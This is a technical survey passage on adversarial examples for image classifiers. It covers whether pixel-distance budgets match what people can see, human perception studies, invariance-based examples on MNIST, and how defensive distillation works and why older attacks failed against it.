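Carlini agreed in 2022 that real attackers may make very large changes or invent a new input, and that the 2016 paper should have said so. He defended the limit to small changes on the grounds that it makes the attacker's task harder, so anyone who succeeds under it could also succeed without it.

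This reasoning supports attacks much better than it supports defences. If an attacker can fool a network by changing each pixel by at most 0.1, an attacker with a limit of 0.3 can use the same image. But a network that resists every change of up to 0.1 may still fail at 0.3, or when the digit moves sideways. Carlini and colleagues write in their 2019 guidelines that resistance to small changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks, but that failure against small changes almost certainly implies failure against realistic ones. It is not certain because some real attackers, such as someone who has to print a picture and hold it up to a camera, cannot set every pixel exactly.

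A distance limit also gives researchers a checkable test. If they claim that a defence resists every change with an L2 distance below 1.5, a single adversarial example at 1.4 refutes the claim. If they claim that it resists every change that "looks natural", people could dispute whether each example counts. Gilmer and colleagues respond that an exact success condition has not made evaluation reliable. Computing a network's worst-case error within a distance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every network, and later attacks had overturned the claims made for 18 defences. This is a strong objection to defences tested only with weak attacks, but the later researchers could show that the claims were false because the condition was exact.

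There are also reasons for the research that don't involve a malicious attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a search for the worst case might find it. Small changes also show how machines differ from people, since a network can outperform people on ordinary images but fail on altered ones that people still recognise.

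Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, described research on small changes as basic science that might later help with security. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the distance limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions mostly trained networks directly against changes within the limit, and these solutions did not seem to carry over.

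## Experiments on what people can see

Psychologists have measured the limits of human sight for well over a century, and researchers can use their methods to test whether people notice a perturbation under given conditions. Studies of adversarial examples that use these methods have mainly tested colour photographs and only occasionally handwritten digits.

### How to measure visibility

In a forced-choice test, a viewer sees the original and the altered image and has to say which one is altered. The viewer may not answer "I can't tell", so cautious viewers have to guess just as bold ones do. Someone who sees no difference will be right about half the time.

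If a viewer is right in 26 of 40 trials, or 65%, this is only weak evidence that they saw the change. Someone who only guessed would get 20 right on average, and 26 or more about 4% of the time. If ten viewers together are right in 260 of 400 trials, the rate is still 65%, but guessing would produce a result at least that good only about once in a billion such experiments. The rate also gives an estimate of how often people saw the change. If they see it in a share s of the trials and guess in the rest, they are right in s + (1 − s)/2 of all trials, so 65% corresponds to s = 30%.

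A result near 50% can still differ from guessing. The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) shifts parts of a photograph slightly. In a test, 93 people saw the original and the altered version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered version in 47.01% of 2,740 judgements, with a margin of 1.96 points. Because 50% lies outside that margin, viewers apparently noticed something in a small share of the trials, about 6% by the formula above, although the paper calls the images almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

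To find a threshold, researchers repeat the test with changes of different sizes. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) describes the result as a psychometric function, a curve of the probability of detection against the strength of the pattern. Suppose viewers are right 52% of the time when some pixels change by 5 grey levels, 68% at 10 levels, 84% at 15 and 97% at 20. The threshold is often set at 75% correct, halfway between guessing and perfection. Drawing a straight line between the results at 10 and 15 levels puts this threshold at about 12 levels. Viewers can sometimes see changes below the threshold. At 10 levels, these viewers would have seen the change in about 36% of the trials.

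In other tests, viewers judge whether two images are the same, or whether a single image looks altered. Their answers depend on how readily they report a difference, so the test has to include unaltered images to reveal false alarms. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered ones when the attack's budget was 16 grey levels and 27.4% when it was 8. The paper concludes that 58% of the altered images pass a human check at the larger budget, but that depends on how many clean images viewers also flagged. If they flagged 40% of the clean images, they detected almost none of the changes, but if they flagged only 5%, they saw the change in more than a third of the altered ones.

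In a quicker method, viewers increase the perturbation themselves and stop when they first notice it. Its size at that point is the just-noticeable difference. Each viewer decides what counts as noticeable, so the method is less strict than forced choice.

### Why viewing conditions matter

Magnification matters a great deal for small images, because a perturbation that is invisible in a small printed figure may be obvious in an enlarged one. At its original size on an ordinary desktop monitor, an MNIST digit is about 7 millimetres wide. From 60 centimetres away, a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels repeats about 20 times per degree of the visual field, and people need much more contrast to see such a fine pattern than a coarser one. Enlarging the digit four times reduces this to about 5 repeats per degree, close to where human sight is most sensitive.

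The rest of the image also affects the threshold. Vision researchers measure this by adding the same grating or noise to both images being compared, which can hide a faint pattern. A photograph's texture can hide a perturbation in the same way, but the black background of an MNIST digit has no texture.

Whether people notice a change depends on viewing time and on how the images are presented. Switching back and forth between the original and the altered image helps people find a faint change, because the altered pixels flicker. Researchers can't fully control the screen or the lighting when people take part from home.

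Instructions also affect what people notice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 people examples of strong and weak perturbations before testing them. Its survey included five versions of each picture, one clean and four perturbed. People prepared this way are more likely to spot a perturbation than someone who comes across a single altered image without warning.

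The answers available to viewers can have a similar effect. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with versions containing an adversarial patch, a perturbation confined to one area. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs for the new attack and 94.5% for an older one. They could also answer that both images looked clean, so a viewer with a faint suspicion did not have to guess. The 4.2% therefore can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing when viewers must pick one image. The difference between the two attacks is still convincing, because the same people judged both.

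### Testing the pixel distances

For a long time, researchers set visibility limits by eye. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, inspected a few hundred altered ImageNet photographs and judged that perturbations from the fast gradient sign method became visible at an L∞ distance of about 0.06, or 15 grey levels. For Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which concentrates its changes on the object, the threshold was about 100 levels. Luo and colleagues called these rough estimates, but the gap suggested that no single L∞ limit would suit every attack.

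Sen, Zhu, Marshall and Nowak tested the distances properly in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Their reasoning was that if a distance matches human sight, every kind of change to a given photograph should become just noticeable at the same distance. They tested this for the whole family of pixel norms,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

which includes L1 (p = 1) and L2 (p = 2) and approaches L∞ as p grows.

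Sen and colleagues tested ten kinds of change on ImageNet photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Two followed the perturbations produced by the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The other eight altered anything from a single colour value to the whole image, always by the same amount per value, brightening dark values and darkening bright ones. Viewers pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, stopped when they noticed it, and could go back to check the original. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who responded correctly to four control trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy.

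The just-noticeable distances differed widely. The table gives one comparison for each of three norms, using the median viewer.

| Norm | Photograph | Change noticed at a small distance | Change noticed at a large distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 96 scattered pixels: 35 | Fast gradient sign noise: 4,190 |
| L2 | Macaw | PGD noise: 4.1 | Whole image: 17.3 |
| L∞ | Cat | Block of 101 by 101 pixels: 0.047 | Block of 8 by 12 pixels: 0.137 |

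L0 fails as a measure of visibility because it doesn't depend on how strongly the chosen pixels change, and viewers noticed the changes only once they were strong enough.

Some other value of p might still work. To rule this out, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. If each value changes by a, the distance is a × 288^(1/p) in both cases, so under any pixel norm, people should notice both changes at the same a. The median viewer noticed the scattered change at 62 grey levels and the change around the eyes at 37, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In the panda photograph, viewers noticed a change to a large central block at 6 levels but needed 9.5 when the change covered the whole picture, even though extending a change can never reduce its pixel norm. Sen and colleagues suggested that the panda's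 black-and-white fur made the edge of the block stand out.

Structural similarity and the earth mover's distance failed the same kind of test. The earth mover's distance treats each image as a collection of pixel values and measures the least total movement needed to turn one collection into the other. Sen and colleagues also compared the images' features in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. For the macaw, the just-noticeable feature distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise. The PGD noise was designed to disrupt this same network, which probably explains much of the gap.

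Of the measures tested, the norm with p = 3 varied least across the just-noticeable images, but it still varied considerably. Three photographs are too few to show that p = 3 is the best choice in general, but a failure on even one is enough to refute a rule that should hold for every photograph.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27, each cited more than 100 times, used pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, half used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

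One result of the experiment supports Carlini and Wagner's claim that viewers would not see their ImageNet perturbations. Their attack used the same network and image size, and its average L2 distance for a random target was 0.96, less than a quarter of the 4.1 at which the median viewer noticed PGD noise on the macaw. The comparison is limited because the 4.1 comes from a single photograph and the two attacks may spread their changes differently.

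### When a small distance changes what people read

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether changes to an image affected what people took it to show, which is an easier question than whether people could see the changes. They recruited 399 people and gave each one 25 images from one of three groups, so nobody saw both an original and its altered version. The first group contained unaltered images, the second contained adversarial examples meant to look normal to people, and the third contained images at a similar distance from the originals that were meant to mislead both people and the network. The figures are the average shares of images that people labelled correctly.

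| Distance | Dataset | Unaltered | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 test, JSMA made the ordinary adversarial examples, changing about 38 pixels on average. A member of the team edited the misleading digits by hand, which took about 35. For the CIFAR-10 tests, Sharif and colleagues used the structural similarity index to steer the attack towards images that were either more similar or less similar to the original at the same distance.

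At these distances, the size of a change does not determine whether people still read the image correctly. But the CIFAR-10 distances were large. Sharif and colleagues used an L2 distance of 6, about 18 times the average for Carlini and Wagner's attack on a random target, and an L∞ distance of 0.1, nearly eight times the average. They found no published L2 limit for imperceptible changes and chose 6 by trial. They also warned that their results did not show that earlier adversarial examples were visible, since an attack may produce images that look harmless even when its distance limit also allows images that would mislead people.

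Sen and colleagues objected that people can notice a change to a normal-sized picture well before it affects how they label the object. Their results therefore count against the assumption that people cannot see a change that is small in measured distance, while Sharif and colleagues' results count against the assumption that such a change preserves the label.

### Learned perceptual distance

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi reported a much better match with human sight for LPIPS, the measure based on a neural network's internal activity. At each layer l and each position in it, the network produces a list of numbers describing that part of the image. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, which gives ĝ, and computes

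d(x, x′)² = Σₗ (1 / wₗhₗ) Σ ‖ĝₗ(x) − ĝₗ(x′)‖²

where the inner sum runs over positions and wₗ and hₗ are the layer's width and height. Dividing by their product stops large layers from dominating. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the usual weights fitted to human judgements.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Viewers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. The test covered seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 judgements. When LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, its average for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that viewers called different. L2 distance did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

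The correlation of 0.94 is between averages over many images. A measure can rank attacks almost perfectly by average visibility and still predict poorly whether people will see the change in a particular image. To support a claim that one altered digit looks the same as its original, the measure needs to be accurate for individual images.

The result may also not carry over to MNIST. The experiment included no digits, and AlexNet learned its features from colour photographs full of texture. A 28-by-28 digit has to be enlarged before AlexNet can process it, and the method of enlargement affects both the features and what a viewer sees. LPIPS might still work well on digits, but someone would have to test it against viewers' judgments.

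### Larger viewer studies

A study can fail to find a difference between original and altered images because it is too small. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires positive evidence that people see the two kinds of image alike. Viewers rate images one at a time from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes only if a statistical test shows that the average rating of its images differs from that of real images by less than 0.2.

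Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that don't limit how much the pixels can change. Each of 346 people rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones. None of the six attacks came close to being imperceptible, although earlier papers had described such attacks that way. Even the least noticeable images had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment.

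One of the six, a recolouring attack called cAdv, had done well in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), where people choosing between images preferred the cAdv version 44% to 48% of the time (50% would be ideal). Fazlija and colleagues' viewers gave cAdv images an average of −1.67, against 0.92 for real photographs. They were asked a different question, and the attack targeted a classifier trained to resist small changes, which probably forced it to alter the photographs more. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) likewise reports that visible marks appear when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably. An attack that is imperceptible against an undefended network may therefore become easy to see when the network is defended.

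Fazlija and colleagues also compared their viewers' ratings with 15 measures of how much an altered image differs from its original. Even the best measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings of individual images. Since these viewers didn't see the original, they judged whether an image looked suspicious rather than whether it had changed. That may partly explain why the measures did so much worse than LPIPS had in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment.

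### Experiments with handwritten digits

Some apparent evidence about MNIST comes from formulas, which cannot show what people see unless someone has checked them against viewers' judgments. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) uses a formula to calculate a "human perceptual distance" of 44.78 for its own altered digits and 80.34 for JSMA's. It concludes that these distances are larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but its CIFAR-10 figures for the same two attacks are higher, at 51.98 and 92.25.

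*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* uses human judgments to guide the search for adversarial images. In each round, a person picks the candidates that look most like the original, and the program generates new ones from those choices. The method worked on MNIST without using a pixel distance. The results show which of the available images looked closest to the original, but a person may still be able to see that the closest one has changed.

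Two experiments used digits altered by earlier attacks. Papernot and colleagues found that people could read digits altered by JSMA, and concluded that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". Zhou and Firestone (2018) disputed this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 100 of these digits and asked them to pick the network's wrong answer. With nine possible answers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. They found that 89% of participants did better than chance, and that the group as a whole did better than chance on 73% of the images. General resemblances between digits, such as 4 and 9, might have helped, but the simplest explanation is that people saw the added marks and worked out which digit they suggested.

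In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues asked 300 people to rate how similar two images of digits were, on a scale from 0 to 10. When the pair was an original and its JSMA version, the rating fell as the total change to the pixels grew, and was about 1.8 points lower for the most altered digits than for the least altered. The participants nearly always recognised that both images showed the same digit. Harding and colleagues concluded that viewers noticed the changes even when they still read the digit correctly. But the researchers had deliberately chosen heavily altered examples, whose changes added up to 54 on average, compared with the 22.5 that Chen and colleagues measured for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with a random target.

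No one seems to have published an experiment that tests whether viewers can see the L2 attack's changes to MNIST digits, or that measures the L2 distance at which such changes become visible, so the claim that these digits look unaltered still depends on Carlini and Wagner's own inspection. Sen and colleagues' results suggest that there may not be a single threshold, because a change of the same L2 distance could be visible on the background but invisible along the edge of a stroke. When the target class is chosen at random, the L2 attack's largest change to any pixel averages about 131 grey levels. On a standard monitor, a black pixel raised by that much emits more than a fifth as much light as a white one, so most people would probably notice it on an enlarged digit placed beside the original.

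## Small changes that turn one digit into another

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A network whose output is unaffected by any change of that size will wrongly classify the new image as a 3. This is an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of the ordinary kind, because the digit changes and the network's output stays the same.

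### Two boundaries

In the notation of Borji's definitions, f(x) is the network's label for an image x and g(x) is the correct one, here the digit that people read. If the network labels x correctly, an altered image x′ within distance ε of it is an invariance-based adversarial example when

f(x′) = f(x) and g(x′) ≠ g(x)

provided people still read x′ as a digit. In an ordinary adversarial example, f changes and g does not.

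Every possible image can be pictured as a point on a map. One line separates the images people read as 3s from those they read as 5s, and the network has its own line. The network misclassifies any image that lies between the two. Consider a circle of radius ε around a particular 3. An undefended network's line may cut through the circle close to the 3, which leaves a strip of ordinary adversarial examples between that line and the human line. Training the network to resist changes pushes its line out of the circle. But if the human line also crosses the circle, the images in the circle beyond it become invariance-based examples, which people read as 5s but the network still classifies as 3s.

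*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 workshop version of the work, gives the simple example of a network that first turns every pixel black or white, with a cut-off at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes smaller than 0.5 rarely affect its classification. But an attacker can add strokes just below the cut-off that make a 1 look like a 4 to people. The network removes these strokes when it converts the pixels, so it still classifies the image as a 1.

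### Why too large a budget forces errors

Consider a series of images between a 4 and a 9 that differ only in t, the brightness of the pixels that close the gap at the top. The L∞ distance between two of these images is the difference in t. Suppose people read a 4 when t is below 0.5 and a 9 otherwise, and the dataset contains a 4 at t = 0.3 and a 9 at t = 0.9.

The nearest image that people read as a 9 is 0.2 away from this 4. A network that resists every change of up to 0.25 must classify images from 0.05 to 0.55 as 4 and images from 0.65 upwards as 9. It then passes every robustness test on both images but misclassifies all the images from 0.5 to 0.55, which people read as 9s. Better training cannot fix this, because the network has to misclassify those images to pass the test.

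A budget of 0.15 avoids the forced error but still allows other mistakes. The network might classify the image at t = 0.05 as a 9, although people read it as a 4. That image is 0.25 from the original, farther than the nearest 9, so no single budget around this 4 includes all the 4s and excludes all the 9s.

Tramèr and colleagues make the same argument for any distance under which an image can be closer to some image of another digit than to some image of its own digit. They also prove that finding a distance without this fault is as hard as recognising the digits perfectly. With such a distance, one could classify a new image by comparing it with one example of each digit and choosing the closest.

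Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network with built-in errors can do well on the MNIST test set because the digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the images that expose these errors may never occur in the data. A network can also rely on features that happen to work on MNIST. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and survives L∞ changes of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 that way.

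### Building the examples

The argument doesn't say how many digits have another digit within a given budget. To find out, Tramèr and colleagues built altered images without consulting any network and asked people to read them. Their L0 attack works as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Such changes should not alter the digit.
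3. Choose the transformed image closest to the original, perhaps a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5.
5. Group the marked pixels into clusters and copy different combinations of clusters into the original. Three clusters give eight combinations.
6. Use a network trained to generate digits to judge which results look most like the new digit.

The last two steps remove changes that don't help turn the 8 into a 3, and halve the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples had a mean of 25.9 changed pixels.

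The L∞ attack aligns the images in the same way but skips the clustering. It chooses a target digit that tends to give convincing results, which is always a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1. It then moves each pixel towards its value in the target image, within the budget. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel that is white in the target becomes 0.3.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the distance limit.

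### What people read

Tramèr and colleagues attacked 100 random test images under L0 and under L∞ with budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. Forty evaluators each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of those who saw an image chose the same new digit. The evaluators made only about 2,000 judgements of altered images, an average of fewer than seven per image. They were reliable on the unmodified digits, all agreeing on 98 of the 100.

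The L0 attack changed the digit in 55 of the 100 images. The table lists the L∞ results and the largest change an attacker can make to a white stroke and a black background under each budget.

| L∞ budget | White stroke dims to | False stroke brightens to | Digit changed, automatic attack | Digit changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

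At a budget of 0.4, a false stroke can be two-thirds as bright as a dimmed real one, which probably explains why the hand-made examples became so much more effective. The automatic attack missed most of the possible digit changes, so its success rates understate how often a digit can be changed within a given budget.

The L0 figure is doubtful because the counts in the 2020 text add up to 107 images. According to that text, at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a new digit for 55 images and on the original digit for 34, and there was no consensus on 18. The text of the workshop version gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for L∞ at 0.3. The higher figures probably include every image for which a new digit was the most common answer, since both versions used that rule to choose images for testing the networks. Even 48 is a large share, given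 that only about 3% of the pixels were changed.

### How robust networks answered

Tramèr and colleagues then gave several networks only the images that people had read as a new digit. The table shows how often each network agreed with the people. An asterisk marks a defence that was not designed to resist changes of that kind or size.

| Network | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
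| Trained against L∞ changes up to 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Trained against L2 changes up to 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L0 sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) designed ABS (analysis by synthesis) to learn a separate model of how each digit varies and classify new images with these models. Its binary version first turns the pixels black or white. The L0 sparse network uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels.

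Every defended network did worse than the undefended one, but the samples are small. The 0.3 column covers only 21 images, so 33% is seven images. The workshop version also reported much lower agreement for its undefended network, 54% for L0 and 0% for L∞. Compared with those figures, two of the defended networks did slightly better than the undefended one under L0, and almost every network scored zero under L∞. The comparison depends heavily on which undefended network the researchers choose.

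Tramèr and colleagues provided stronger evidence by training networks of one design against progressively larger changes. The larger the change allowed in training (the budget), the less often the networks agreed with people on the altered images. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. The forced-error argument doesn't predict this, because the altered images lay well outside those budgets. The training must therefore have made the networks ignore changes beyond those it required them to ignore.

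Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern in another MNIST network. Training it against L∞ changes of up to 0.3 reduced its accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Rauter and colleagues also trained a network on both invariance-based and ordinary adversarial examples, after ten people had relabelled 500 generated images because the attack's own labels were unreliable. This network scored 71% on the invariance-based examples and 79% on ordinary adversarial examples, compared with 57.9% and 88.9% for the network trained only on the latter.

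Zhang and colleagues had proved that their network gives the original label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, including those in which the digit had not changed, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even when people no longer read the image as that digit.

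### The L2 case

Tramèr and colleagues did not build invariance-based examples for L2 on MNIST, although Carlini and Wagner's main attack uses that distance. The L2 experiment in the workshop version used artificial points on two spheres in 500 dimensions. No one seems to have since measured how large an L2 change must be before people read an MNIST image as a different digit.

The L0 examples give a rough estimate of the L2 distance needed to turn one digit into another. If 25 pixels each change by between 0.5 and 1, the L2 distance is between √25 × 0.5 = 2.5 and √25 × 1 = 5. Some digits can therefore become others within a distance of 5, and perhaps within 2.5. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average distance of 2.60 to reach the hardest wrong label. An attack designed to turn one digit into another with the smallest L2 distance might need less than the L0 examples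 did.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) uses the distances between MNIST training images to calculate a lower limit on any classifier's error on those images under attack. If two images of different digits are less than 2ε apart, an attacker with a budget of ε can turn both into the image halfway between them, and no classifier can label both correctly. The limit was 0 for L2 budgets of 1.52 and 2.0, so hardly any images of different digits can be less than 4 apart. Such conflicts therefore cannot explain the error rates of the best networks with proven robustness, which were 27% and 44% at these budgets.

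At larger budgets, conflicts become more common. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, the upper bound on the best achievable error rises sharply once the budget reaches about 3.0. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) reports that robust training failed to separate 3s from 7s beyond an L2 budget of 3.8. But neither paper includes human judgments of the images in between, which may look like another digit at a much smaller distance.

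### Whether smaller budgets avoid the problem

One answer is to use perturbation budgets too small to change the digit. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the usual budgets are already small compared with the distances between classes. They give 0.1 as the typical budget for MNIST and found that training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart in L∞ distance.

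They also proved that if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes of up to r. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For MNIST, r is about 0.37, so by this result an accurate classifier could also be robust to changes of up to 0.3.

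The test isn't enough, because in the human study the automatic attack still changed the digit in up to 21% of cases at a budget of 0.3. Two dataset images can be far apart even when a small change to one of them changes the digit people see, as with the 4 and the 9 in the earlier example. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the available images, which may not represent everything a classifier could encounter.

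Their reply is more convincing when each pixel can change by at most 0.1. White strokes then stay at 0.9 or above and false strokes on a black background cannot exceed 0.1, so an attacker could hardly turn a clearly written digit into another. No study with people seems to have checked this. However, much of the work on robust MNIST networks uses a limit of 0.3 or even 0.4, where people did read new digits.

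A smaller budget also makes the test easier to pass. Sharif and colleagues warned that lower limits might stop attackers from misleading people but also exclude attacks that fool networks. On the network design that Carlini and Wagner attacked, half the digits needed an L∞ change of more than 0.134, even with a newer attack. An undefended network might therefore seem robust on more than half the digits at a budget of 0.1.

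Small budgets may not be safe on colour photographs either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network with the usual L∞ budget of 8 grey levels, or about 0.03. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes were at least 0.212 apart, nearly seven times that budget. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small study with people that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. Some may have been hard to recognise before the attack, since Sharif and colleagues' viewers mislabelled 7% to 9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

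An attack may leave a digit readable even when its budget is large enough to turn it into another. People could still read most of the digits that Papernot and colleagues altered with JSMA, although the attack could change up to 112 pixels, more than four times as many as Tramèr and colleagues typically needed to create a new digit. JSMA selected pixels to mislead a network rather than people. With more robust networks, changes that mislead the network can also mislead people. Schott and colleagues found that most adversarial examples against ABS moved strongly towards the point where people would start to see the other digit. If a minimal-distortion attack ends at such an image, people may disagree about whether the network's new classification is a mistake.

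## The test of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks with defensive distillation particularly in mind. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had described this training method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, and it made adversarial examples almost impossible to find with an existing attack. Carlini and Wagner showed that the adversarial examples still existed, and that the older attacks had failed largely for numerical reasons.

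### How the defence works

Researchers first used distillation to compress a large network into a small one. The large network gives each training image a probability for every class, and the small network learns to reproduce these probabilities instead of the labels. The probabilities carry extra information, since a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which shows that the two digits can look alike. For defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size. They hoped the softer labels would keep the second network from becoming overconfident, so that its output would change more smoothly from one image to the next.

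The method adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z₉/T))

Ordinary softmax has T = 1, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, with its softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its ten probabilities as the image's new label.
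3. Train a second network of the same design on these new labels, again at temperature T.
4. Put the second network into use with T set back to 1.

The seven from earlier sections illustrates this effect numerically. Its logits are 8.5 for "7", 3.5 for "9" and 0 for every other digit.

| Logits for "7", "9" and each other digit | T | Probability of "7" | Probability of "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5, 3.5, 0 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
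| 8.5, 3.5, 0 | 100 | 0.108 | 0.102 |
| 850, 350, 0 | 100 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| 850, 350, 0 | 1 | 1 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ |

Dividing the original logits by 100 makes all ten digits almost equally likely. Training rewards a probability near 1 for the correct digit, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to make up for the division. The fourth step then removes the division but keeps the large logits. The probability of "9" is now smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold, so a computer stores it as zero.

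Papernot and colleagues argued mathematically that distillation makes a network less sensitive. If the logits stay fixed, raising T shrinks the gradient of every probability. They expected the trained weights to keep this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, though they said the point needed further formal analysis. The argument is weak because it assumes fixed logits. If the logits grow a hundredfold during training at T = 100, they cancel the division by T, and the weights have no reduction in sensitivity to keep.

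### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA, the L0 attack their group had devised. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried all nine wrong labels for each image, changing at most 112 values per attempt.

| Training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
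| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At a distillation temperature of T = 100, only four of the 900 attack attempts on MNIST succeeded. The defence reduced accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.28 percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated how many pixels an attacker had to change. The average rose from 1.55% of an MNIST image (about 12 pixels) without distillation to 13.79% (about 108 pixels) at T = 20. Since their attack, JSMA, stopped at 112 pixels, the higher average probably comes mostly from failed attempts. If so, it reflects JSMA's cutoff more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

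They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, including Szegedy and colleagues' search and the fast gradient sign method. But they argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of it. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tested the fast gradient sign method. With changes of 0.3 per pixel, it succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

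### Why the older attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled network at T = 100 and measured its logits. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. At T = 1, most of the wrong digits' probabilities therefore rounded to zero, and so did the gradients. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction in which to change the image.

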